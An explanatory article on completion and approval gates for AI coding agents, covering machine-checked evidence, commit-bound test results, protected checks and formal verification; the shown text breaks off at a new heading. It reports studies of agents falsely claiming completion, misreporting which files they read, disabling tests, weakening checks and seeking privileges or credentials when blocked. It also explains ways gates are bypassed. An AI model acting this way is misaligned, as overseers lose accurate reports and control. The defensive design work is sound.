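# AI coding agents that finish only on machine-checked evidence and need human sign-off for irreversible actions

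## Why should an agent not decide for itself that it has finished?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known examples. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which doesn't specify who decides when to stop. Usually the model decides, and the loop ends when it stops issuing commands and writes a message saying the work is complete.

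Another design takes that decision away from the model by using a *completion gate*, a check outside the agent that alone can mark a task as done. It also uses an *approval gate*, which holds an action until a person permits it, but only for actions that nobody can undo. Both gates take time and money, so they need a stronger justification than the fact that agents make mistakes. People make mistakes too, and they still close their own tasks.

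### One task, from request to deployment

The owner of an online shop might ask a coding agent to let customers save more than one delivery address. The agent starts work on a copy of the shop's *repository*, which holds all the project's files and the history of their changes. A language model only produces text, so the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, opens the files, runs the model's commands and enforces limits on them.

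Engineers also use the harness to make up for a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in at once. The model was stopping for a reason unrelated to the state of the work, and the engineers responded by adding resets of that text to the harness.

In the shop, the agent adds a table to the database, edits the checkout page and writes some tests, which are short programs that run part of the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It saves the work as a *commit*, a snapshot of the code with its own identifier. Any later edit needs a new commit with a different identifier. The agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the commit to the main version of the code, which other people can read and comment on. This triggers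 *continuous integration*, a service that builds the software on a separate machine and runs the tests there. If the results look right and a reviewer agrees, someone *merges* the pull request, making the change part of the main version. *Deployment* puts that version on the servers that customers use. In this case, it also runs a script that copies the old addresses into the new table and deletes the column that used to hold them.

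The agent can declare itself done at any point in this chain. Nothing in the model makes the agent wait for continuous integration, and the owner may be away while it works and read only the final message.

Until recently, people wrote most code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic did the counting itself, using lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude, and a company that sells a coding agent is not a typical software firm. But agents' share of the work is also growing on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, where they started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Citing the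 same GitHub survey, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that 90% of pull requests involving an agent were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those where GitHub detected none. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

### Claims and evidence

"All tests pass" in an agent's final message is a claim that may well be true, but a reader can't tell from the message alone. *Evidence* for it would be the recorded result of a check, tied to the exact version of the code that was checked. Here, that means a log the model did not write, showing which tests ran, on which commit, and what they output.

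*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports of their work with the agents' own records, using real conversations between developers and agents. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. A report can misdescribe some detail of work that succeeded, so this figure is not the rate of *false completion*, meaning a task marked as done that does not meet its specification. But overstated success was the most common fault in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, accounting for 69.3% of them.

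In one case, a database lacked some of its tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. The agent had made the edit, but running the program once would have shown that its claim about the effect was false.

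Asking the agent to check again does not prove that the work is finished, because its answer is just another claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify its work item by item. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including "executable verification", and that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer's next message was an error report showing that the database had no column with the name the feature needed.

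In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files, then used the tool logs to check which files the agents had opened. This left little room to dispute whether a report was false. The files fitted within every model's limits, the prompts did not pressure agents to lie, and a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as covered. Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, more often through an explicit claim of full coverage (52.8%) than through silence (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The results show that current models misreport even which files they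 have opened, but the percentages may not carry over to the shop's checkout page, because the tasks were reviews rather than code changes and a language model sorted the final reports into categories.

When agents misreport their work, they tend to claim they have finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a harness can mostly accept an agent's reports of failure and reserve its checks for claims of success.

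The same benchmark shows why evidence must be tied to a specific version of the program. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the model had never run the version it delivered. Even if an earlier version worked, a log from that version would not show that the delivered one does.

### Two harms, two gates

If the shop's agent declares the address feature complete, but the checkout page still prints the first address whichever one the customer picks, that is a false completion. Somebody notices and a later commit fixes it, so the harm is mostly lost time and frustration. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, clearing up a disputed claim took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of agent time.

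Now suppose the deployment script loses the flat numbers while copying addresses, then deletes the old column, and the shop has no backup. No later commit can restore the flat numbers. Deleting the column is therefore an *irreversible action*, one whose effects no available later action can undo without unreasonable expense or effort.

A completion gate does little against the second harm, because it sits at the end of the task and the agent runs commands throughout. Willison writes that an agent running commands unattended may delete or mangle things the user cares about, leak source code or passwords, or serve as a base for attacks on other machines. All of these can happen before the agent claims to have finished, and passing the tests afterwards repairs none of them. Tests also can't establish whether the owner is willing to lose the old column, so someone with the authority to make that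 decision has to approve it.

An approval gate is a poor defence against false completion. The person approving a merge sees a summary, which the agent may well have written, and would have to run the tests to find out whether the feature works. A machine does that more reliably. Asking for approval more often does not help much either. Coding agents by default ask permission for almost every command, which Willison says is tedious and makes them much less useful, and every tool he discusses has a mode that turns the questions off. Because human attention is scarce, it makes sense to reserve it for the few actions where no other safeguard is enough.

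One of these harms can lead to the other. Once the faulty checkout page is live, parcels go to the wrong houses, and some will not come back. Deployment can therefore need both evidence that the code is right and a person's approval of the effects of releasing it.

### Done with respect to what?

A completion gate has to compare the program with something. The vocabulary for that something comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who published "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997. By Zave's own account, the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had cleared up some basic questions, such as what a requirement is. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the framework to coding agents with four letters:

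- $R$, the requirement: what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- $S$, the specification: what the software must do, in terms of things it can sense and control.
- $W$, the assumptions about the environment: what holds in the world whether or not anyone builds the software.
- $P$, the program.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which condenses the 1997 paper for students, uses grammatical mood to mark the difference. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while environment assumptions are statements of fact that can be wrong.

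Two conditions have to hold:

$$P \models S \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \wedge W \models R$$

In words, the program must satisfy the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions must secure the requirement.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives an example in which the second condition fails while the first holds. The requirement is that only authorised people enter a building. Software cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone enters a valid password. This meets the requirement only on the assumption that authorised people have passwords, remember them and keep them secret. That may be true in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, $W$ is different, so unauthorised people get in even though the same program $P$ still meets the same specification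 $S$.

The difference limits what a gate can check. Easterbrook points out that, given a sufficiently precise specification and full knowledge of the program and its computer, whether $P$ satisfies $S$ is an objective question that a machine could conceivably answer. Whether $S$ and $W$ secure $R$ depends on having found the right requirements and the true facts about the world. In the shop, continuous integration can establish that the label shows the address the customer picked, but not that the courier's drivers read the second line.

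### The producer does not certify its own work

The principle behind the completion gate is older than language models. Sion and April note that standards for critical software already require verification by someone other than the developer. IEEE 1012, the general standard on verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more verification and independence as the software becomes more critical. Sion and April apply the principle to agents by separating the *builder*, the agent that writes the code, from the *verifier*, a separate agent or tool that produces evidence about it. The verifier has no access to the builder's conversation or reasoning, the builder's loop cannot start, configure or stop it, and it is not rewarded for a passing result.

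Sion and April give two reasons to doubt that training models to be honest about their work will make this arrangement unnecessary. Even an honest builder can misread the specification and write both the code and the tests from the same misreading, so the tests pass despite the mistake. And a builder that reads the specification correctly still tests only the cases it thought of.

The second problem appeared in their own experiment, which planted 46 faults in three small services. The builder's original programs were correct, but its tests caught fewer of the planted faults than a verifier working from a fresh context did (p = 0.006). Using a verifier from a different company did not improve detection further, which is a little surprising, though the experiment covered only three services. The independent verifier was also sometimes wrong, as its checks occasionally required behaviour that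 was not in the specification.

A *formal proof* is another way to avoid relying on the producer's word. It is a mathematical argument that code meets its specification for every permitted input, and a program checks the argument. Developers who ask an agent for proof that its code works usually mean evidence, such as a test log. A thousand passing tests are evidence but not a formal proof, while a formal proof that a checker has accepted is unusually strong evidence.

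*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted supplier by checking a mathematical proof. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that foreign code may perform and under what conditions. A fixed procedure then turns the program and the policy into a single logical formula that can be proved only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier finds the proof and ships it with the code. The recipient recomputes the formula from the code it received, so the supplier cannot substitute an easier one, and checks the proof against it. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. In the rare cases where it succeeds, the code that arrived is still safe to run.

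The supplier does the hard part, finding the proof, while the recipient's check is quick and simple. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* had already applied the idea in 1996 to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which could then accept outside code without monitoring it as it ran. The recipient has to trust only the checking machinery and the soundness of its own policy. These form the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for a check's result to be reliable.

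The aviation standards require someone other than the producer to gather the evidence. Proof-carrying code instead lets the producer supply all of it, by any method, provided that the recipient decides what the evidence must show and runs the check. This arrangement is attractive for coding agents because nobody needs to understand how the model arrived at its proof.

The recipient gets exactly the guarantees that the policy specifies. Necula's worked example is a hand-written routine that adds up a list of integers. The proof establishes that the routine reads only permitted memory and returns an integer. A routine that ignored the list and always returned zero would pass the same check.

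## How does a completion gate work?

With a completion gate, a software team is like the recipient in proof-carrying code, except that it usually relies on a build and a set of tests instead of a mathematical proof. The gate is easiest to describe as a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only under fixed conditions.

A task like the shop's address feature needs four states. In the *working* state, the agent edits files and runs commands as it sees fit. When it proposes that the task is done, the task moves to *checking*. A *runner*, a separate machine that the agent can't control, fetches the exact commit the agent submitted, runs the required checks on it and records the results. The gate is a short program that compares these results with a fixed list of checks. If every check on the list passed, the task becomes *done*. If not,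 it goes back to *working* and the agent gets the error messages. Once the agent uses up its retry budget, a limited number of attempts, the task becomes *stopped* and goes to a person.

```
required = list of checks, read from protected settings

repeat up to MAX_ATTEMPTS times:
    proposal = agent works until it proposes "done" or "blocked"
    if proposal is "blocked":
        return STOPPED, with the agent's report and the log

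    commit  = hash of the submitted code
    results = runner runs every check in required on commit

    unmet = every check in required whose result is missing,
            or belongs to another commit, or is not PASS
    if unmet is empty and the code is still at commit:
        return DONE, with the results

    send unmet and the error messages to the agent

return STOPPED, with the log of every attempt
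```

The condition for `DONE` does not depend on anything the agent writes in its final message. If the agent cannot change the settings or the runner, it can influence the result only through the code it submits.

The log should keep failed attempts. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a workflow in which new entries never overwrite old ones, so a failure stays on record even after a retry succeeds. A person who takes over a stopped task can then see what the agent has already tried.

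### Reviewers with and without a veto

Many teams already have a second model comment on an agent's work, so a completion gate needs to add something those comments don't. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its system takes a task through planning, execution, review, reflection and completion, and treats "reviewed", "tested" and "done" as claims that need evidence. A task advances only on fresh, machine-verifiable evidence about the current state of the source files. Otherwise, the system repairs the work, openly accepts a lesser result or stops. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate accepts under stated trust assumptions, not a formal proof.

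The main experiment had 9,240 runs under several control policies. In the runs with injected faults, the team counted how often the loop delivered code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with an ordinary loop on a fixed computing budget, and in 2 of 1,800 with the gated loop. The team had registered this comparison in advance, and the difference is 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). Under another policy, which used nearly as much computation as the gated loop and had a reviewer that could advise but not block, it happened in 14 of 1,800 runs. Going by these counts, advice alone prevented about half of the bad deliveries, and the power to block prevented most of the rest.

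The team tested its own tool on 24 tasks, with models from a single family. The many runs repeat the same few problems, and planted faults can't show how often the gate would matter in ordinary work. The engine also passed all ten of the team's test scenarios without a false "done" and rejected all 18 kinds of tampering with its records, but the team devised those tests as well. Outsiders could not readily repeat them, because although the paper calls the implementation open-source, Proof-or-Stop's GitHub page still listed the code as in preparation for release in August 2026. The team also used the system on its own software, which gives more natural evidence. Reviews there produced 1,007 findings across 565 pieces of work. In what the project's page calls the deep set, a subset of these, independent review raised 93% of the findings while the author's own tests were passing.

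Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, gives a theorem that states what a gate needs in order to prevent false completion. Write $c_i$ for a check, $g_i$ for the condition that it is supposed to establish, and $G$ for the goal. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Whenever $c_i$ passes, $g_i$ is true.
- The task can reach `DONE` only if every $c_i$ actually ran and passed.
- The conditions together imply the goal: $g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge g_n \Rightarrow G$.

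A task marked `DONE` has therefore met its goal. The argument goes from passing checks to true conditions, then from true conditions to the goal. This is a pen-and-paper proof about the gate, and it applies to the agent's code only if all three assumptions hold. Only the second assumption is a property of the gate's own program. The other two depend on the strength of the checks and on who chose them, which are harder problems.

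Under these assumptions, Deng's gate can miss a real completion when a check wrongly fails, but it can't accept a false one. In a pilot with four small tasks, the gated agent wrote correct code for all four but left two open because its 15 minutes ran out before the final check. In the main test, with 1,050 runs per system, the gated agent falsely claimed success in 0.95% of runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its mistakes and tries again, and 25.05% for StateFlow. StateFlow also guides the agent through a state machine, so a state machine is evidently not enough without a condition on its last state. Deng attributes the remaining 0.95% to failures of the third assumption. A model writes the list of checks, and in earlier trials a weak model turned a request for `hello.py` into a check on `hellopy.py`.

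### One result for one version

Git, which most projects use to record their history, identifies each commit by a *hash*, a short string computed from the commit's contents, so nobody can mistake a result filed under one hash for a result about another version. A gate that accepts only results filed under the delivered version's hash would have rejected the untested program that GPT-5.6 Sol delivered in *AgentSWE*.

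GitHub has this part built in. A team can make its main version a *protected branch*, which accepts changes only on conditions the team sets, and name the *required status checks* that must pass before a merge. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, passes from earlier commits do not count, so an agent that changes even one line after passing has to run the checks again. Rerunning them even when the agent has only edited a comment means that nobody has to judge which edits are harmless, a decision that should not be left to the agent.

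If a colleague has changed the checkout page in the meantime, the two changes may work separately but fail together. To catch this, GitHub can test a trial merge of the agent's commit with the current main version. If the trial merge has a result, that result must be a pass, rather than the result for the agent's own commit.

Evidence can become outdated even when nobody changes the code. Suppose the shop's owner decides that customers may save at most five addresses. A test log from the day before is still accurate, but it doesn't cover the new limit. *Correct Is Not Governed* deals with this by voiding whatever depended on the changed fact and repeating only that work.

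Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, applies the same binding to the log. The agents answered questions from data rather than writing code. To finish, an agent had to submit a certificate linking each part of its answer to entries in the log, along with hashes of the log and of the task description. A fixed program then recomputed the answer from those entries. It accepted none of 288 cases with a planted fault, whereas the completion check from an existing agent accepted 252. Liu planted faults of kinds that the program was built to detect, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other kinds. Liu also warns that a hash can reveal that someone changed a record but is not a signature. Whoever writes the log can invent a consistent one from the start, so the runner should write it.

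The software should also compute the hashes itself. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict gate that accepted a report only if the identifiers of the task, the code, the report and several other records all matched, but left much of the work of assembling those identifiers to the model. None of the 19 scored runs reached the final state, although seven had produced code that passed hidden tests. Eight runs, the largest group of failures, failed because the report did not match the code it described. An ordinary agent without the gate solved 14 of 20 tasks in the same 30 minutes. The team stopped the study early after seeing interim results and calls it exploratory, but zero out of 19 is hard to dismiss. The team proposes keeping the identity checks and having the runtime fill in every value it can calculate.

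### Files and settings out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the tests or the list of required checks can pass the gate by weakening the tests or shortening the list. Both should be kept where the agent can't change them, though it could perhaps be allowed to read them.

*Hooks* do part of this job inside the agent's session. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each tool use. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* for Claude Code includes one that compares a file's path with a list of protected patterns and blocks the edit if they match. A team can add its test files and the hook's own settings to that list. However, the example runs before the agent's Edit and Write tools, so it would miss changes made with a shell command. It is safer for the runner to replace the test files with its own copies before it starts, as Zhao and colleagues did when they scored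 their runs. The agent can still add tests but can't remove the existing ones.

The record of test results needs protection too. GitHub's *Status checks* says that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. An agent with that permission could mark its own tests as passed without running them. One solution is for the agent to work in a *fork*, a separate copy of the repository, and have no rights over the original.

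Even with all of this in place, the agent still controls one part of the testing equipment, the program under test. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a run in which Devstral, a small coding model, edited a function in the Python web framework Django and used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function as it starts up, so the runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites. Devstral reported the bug as fixed. Gao then let the runner start with the original function and restored Devstral's version just before the tests began, and both suites failed.

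### Checks that never ran

The agent's job is to edit the program under test, so that program can't be locked, but the gate can treat a missing result as "not done". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a gate *fail-open* if work continues after an error, a timeout or missing evidence, and *fail-closed* if the gate blocks the work or passes it to someone else.

Common tools can allow a merge when a required check hasn't run, and this is easy to overlook. On GitHub, if a filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge. But if a condition skips a single job, GitHub reports that job as "Success", even when it is a required check. GitHub also skips any job that depends on a failed one, so if a team requires only the last job in a chain, an earlier failure may not block the merge. CircleCI, a rival testing service, had also planned to report skipped jobs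 as successes. It announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would report nothing for them instead, so that required checks have to run and pass.

Claude Code has a similar trap. The online guide *Agentic Software Engineering* recommends a *stop hook*, which runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and keeps it going until they pass. Whether the hook blocks the agent depends on its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that 2 blocks the agent but 1, the usual code for failure, does not. The Python testing tool pytest exits with 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only calls pytest would let the agent finish with failing tests. The hook script has to exit with 2 on every failure, including its own crashes. A stop hook is a useful early check, but it can't replace the runner because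 it tests the agent's working files on the agent's machine.

A task stays open whether its checks failed or did not run, but the gate should tell the agent which happened. An agent told only "failed" may look for the fault in the wrong place. In another of Gao's cases, a model had deleted a return value that pytest needed at startup, so none of the four checks ran. The original bug showed up as a failure only after the return value was restored and the checks ran again.

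### Reading the results

A language model can read a test log correctly and still fail to judge whether the task is done. Gao tested this judgment separately by giving models the recorded results of checks and asking for a verdict. In one condition, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but reached the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it wrongly declined to decide.

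A second experiment had nearly the opposite result. All 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others claimed more than the check had covered. The experiments used only 13 and nine tasks, and stronger models may well do better. Still, a program that tests whether a recorded status equals `PASS` makes neither kind of mistake and takes almost no compute.

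A gate program can also be written to report more than its checks establish. One Django issue asked for an output object's `flush()` command, which pushes waiting text out immediately, to take effect on the underlying stream. A Qwen model's patch flushed the stream on every write but left the explicit command ineffective. The patch passed the official test, which writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks only whether the stream was flushed at some point. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. It also crashed on output objects that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. It was still true that the official test had passed on that commit, and a gate should record no more than that.

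### Permission to give up

Some tasks can't succeed, and a loop that accepts only success gives the agent a reason to bypass whatever is blocking it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment around them, for example by making the source files read-only. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash found within five steps that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. It went on to seek those privileges, try to read protected credentials and disable the failing test, until it reached its 80-step limit.

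Across eight models, agents gathered enough evidence to recognise the problem in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, but about a third still used up their whole budget. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, and telling them this was an acceptable way to finish, cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. Requests for unsafe workarounds after agents had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The "blocked" exit in the pseudocode is therefore worth having for safety as well as for saving budget.

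It doesn't work for every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and did better when the harness itself detected signs of an impasse and prompted a review. Some agents gave up on tasks they could have completed with a retry. Their reports nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% described the agent's progress and testing only in part. The harness can supply the missing detail by attaching the log of every attempt. It should not treat failed checks alone as proof that a task is impossible. Liu requires a separate rule for that, because a failed check shows only that the evidence so far is insufficient.

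### A gate for formal proofs

The same machinery can be used for work whose product is a formal proof. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, formerly called Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument. In early trials, the agent reported success with theorems still unproved, or after finishing only some of several theorems. Once, it compiled a test file it had written and concluded that the original task was complete.

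The team responded with a controller that has six states: one for the start, one for execution, and two each for the outcomes of compilation and the task. Any edit to the source returns the task to execution and voids the last compiler result. When the model stops calling tools, the controller requires a successful compilation and then runs a check specific to the type of task. For a proof, it finds the requested theorems in the intended file and confirms that each has a complete proof block. It rejects `Admitted`, which makes Rocq accept a statement without proof. If the check fails, the model gets feedback and the loop continues.

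Xie and colleagues admit a weakness in how the controller handles axioms, which are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. The controller checks the requested theorem but doesn't reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file. An agent could declare the theorem's own statement as an axiom under another name, cite it in a one-line proof and pass. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the team used this feature to audit its results, but the controller doesn't run that audit before closing a task.

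The controller has other weaknesses. For tasks that create or modify files, success again depends partly on a language model's judgment that the goal has been met. The design includes a state for failed tasks, but no path leads to it, and the program records failures in a separate field. Xie and colleagues report no success rates and kept no logs of individual runs, so it is unknown how often an agent has used the gap. Closing it would mean changing what counts as passing the check, since the states and the rule about edits already work as intended.

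## What do type checks, tests and proofs each establish?

Deng's theorem about completion gates assumes that whenever a check passes, the condition it is supposed to establish is true. Some kinds of check come much closer to this than others, and a very short function is enough to show the differences. It splits a restaurant bill, in whole cents, among a number of people:

```
def split(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
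    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, and the last line builds a list with one equal share per person. Four people splitting 100 cents pay 25 each, but three people pay 33 each, for a total of 99, one cent less than they owe the restaurant.

### Reading the code without running it

*Static analysis* examines a program's text without running it. Its most common form is the *type check*, which confirms that every operation gets the kind of value it needs. Here, it confirms that the division gets whole numbers (`int`) and that the function returns a list of them. It would reject a call that passed the restaurant's name as the total.

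This result holds for every possible input, which no amount of testing can match. But it is a weak result, since the faulty function passes just because `[33, 33, 33]` is a list of whole numbers.

Other static analysers look for likely mistakes, such as dividing by a value that might be zero. `split(100, 0)` passes the type check, because 0 is a whole number, and then crashes. An analyser can warn about the division, but it can't always determine which values will reach it, so it may also warn when the rest of the program never passes a zero.

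### Running it

An *example test* runs the code on an input that somebody chose, like the tests in the shop. For the bill, the test `split(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]` passes. A test with three people would have caught the fault, but the agent didn't think to write one.

With *property-based testing*, the programmer instead states a condition that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For the bill, the condition is `sum(split(total, people)) == total`. If the tool chooses between one and ten for the number of people and spreads the totals evenly, about 71% of its inputs leave a remainder, so it should find the lost cent within a few tries.

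The hard part is thinking of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer them from the code and documentation of 100 Python packages. One bug it found closely resembles the bill example. A function in an Amazon cloud library splits a dictionary into chunks, and the agent tested whether the chunks recombine into the original. They didn't, because the function returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers merged a fix.

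In a sample of 50 of the agent's bug reports, only 56% described valid bugs. It reported a bug in a date library because the library's Easter sometimes fell on a weekday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, since the calendars differ. A failed property shows that the code and the property are inconsistent, but someone still has to work out which is wrong.

*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and usually checks for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. It would soon trigger the crash in `split` with zero people, but it would miss the lost cent, which doesn't cause a crash.

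*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. Suppose someone has repaired the function so that the first few people each pay one leftover cent:

```
share, left = divmod(total, people)
return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

Three people now pay 34, 33 and 33. The tool might change `share + 1` to `share`, which loses the cent again. The test with four people still passes because 100 divides evenly by 4, so the tool reports a fault that the tests can't detect.

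That test runs every line of the function, so it has 100% *coverage*, a popular measure of how thorough tests are. Research that Sion and April cite found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's ability to find faults once suite size is taken into account. Detecting planted faults does correlate with detecting real ones.

### How much 3,000 passes rule out

Random tests have one advantage over hand-picked ones: simple arithmetic gives a limit on what they could have missed. If the function fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, then $n$ independent random tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

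$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one bill in a thousand. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passes.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tool never generates a total above 10,000 cents, passing the tests puts no limit on how often the code fails for larger bills. Many property-based tools are also designed to favour awkward values such as zero. This finds faults faster, but it makes the test inputs unlike what customers enter.

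Letting the agent retry weakens the bound further. A version that fails on one bill in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 fresh tests. If an agent submits ten such versions, each to fresh tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If every attempt uses the same 3,000 inputs, the agent can adjust its code to them, and the bound no longer holds.

### Covering every input

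*Deductive verification* uses a formal proof to show that a function meets its *contract* for every permitted input. The contract consists of a *precondition*, which must be true when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it returns. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates contracts written by language models, uses the standard notation $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$: for any input that satisfies $P$ and on which the program $C$ terminates, the output satisfies $Q$. A program that runs forever satisfies every such contract, so termination needs a separate formal proof.

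For the bill, the precondition is that the total is not negative and there is at least one person. The postcondition is that the list has one share per person and the shares add up to the total. Here is a version with a loop, in which each person in turn pays an equal part of whatever is left, rounded down:

```
paid = 0
left = total
for i from 0 to people - 1:
    share = left // (people - i)
    charge person i that share
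    paid = paid + share
    left = left - share
```

Three people pay 33, 33 and 34. A verifier can't run this loop for every possible number of people, so it needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. In this case it is `paid + left = total`. From the contract and the invariant, the verifier generates *proof obligations*, logical statements that together establish the contract:

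- Before the first pass, $0 + \text{total} = \text{total}$.
- Each pass preserves the sum, because $(\text{paid} + \text{share}) + (\text{left} - \text{share}) = \text{paid} + \text{left}$.
- After the last pass, $\text{left} = 0$, so $\text{paid} = \text{total}$.

The third holds because the last person's share is whatever is left divided by one. To prove this, the verifier needs a second invariant stating that nothing is left once everyone has paid. The precondition matters here because with zero people, the loop would never run and the whole bill would remain unpaid. The verifier must also prove that the loop never divides by zero, which is true because `i` is always smaller than `people`.

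An *automatic solver* can prove obligations as easy as these. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes them to a solver called Z3. For harder mathematics, people and models use a *proof assistant* such as Rocq or Lean. The person or model supplies the steps, with as much automation as they like, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules of logic. A bug in the automation can waste time but can't get a false step past a correct kernel. Dafny users have to trust more software, including both the solver and the translation from code to obligations. With either approach, anyone who runs the resulting program also trusts a compiler and the hardware.

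### A correct proof of too little

The contract for splitting the bill is incomplete. It requires one share per person and shares that add up to the total, so code that charges the first person everything and the others nothing also satisfies it. A formal proof that this code meets the contract succeeds and is valid.

The specification must also require that any two shares differ by at most one cent. Together, the conditions determine the amounts, but not who pays any extra cents. Proving the new condition for the loop requires another invariant, that the money left is always between $q$ and $q+1$ cents for each person still to pay, where $q$ is the total divided by the number of people, rounded down.

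| Check | Drops the remainder (33, 33, 33) | Charges one person (100, 0, 0) | Shares out the remainder (34, 33, 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | passes | passes | passes |
| Example test: 100 cents, 4 people | passes | fails | passes |
| Shares add up | fails | passes | passes |
| Shares add up and differ by at most one cent | fails | fails | passes |

The one example test missed the original fault, but it catches the unfair version that the first formal proof accepted. Tests are therefore still useful after verification succeeds, because they can expose a condition that nobody wrote down. In an example with Claude Opus 4.5 from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the verifier accepted the method body in each of several attempts, and tests then showed that some of the postconditions were wrong.

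Weak postconditions can look reasonable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so (3, 6) satisfies it despite the common factor of 3. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts `ensures true`, a postcondition that every result satisfies. A precondition that no input can satisfy has the same effect, because the contract then covers no inputs.

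Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how much missing postconditions can distort a reported success rate. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that generates programs in Dafny, and ran it on 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The system wrote its expected results as statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny had established that these programs were well formed and terminated, among other things, but not that they gave the right answers.

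The team's system rejects code unless at least one of its postconditions refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.82% on another. A claim that code is "verified" is hard to interpret without the contract, and verification cannot determine who should write that contract.

### "Not proved" is different from "false"

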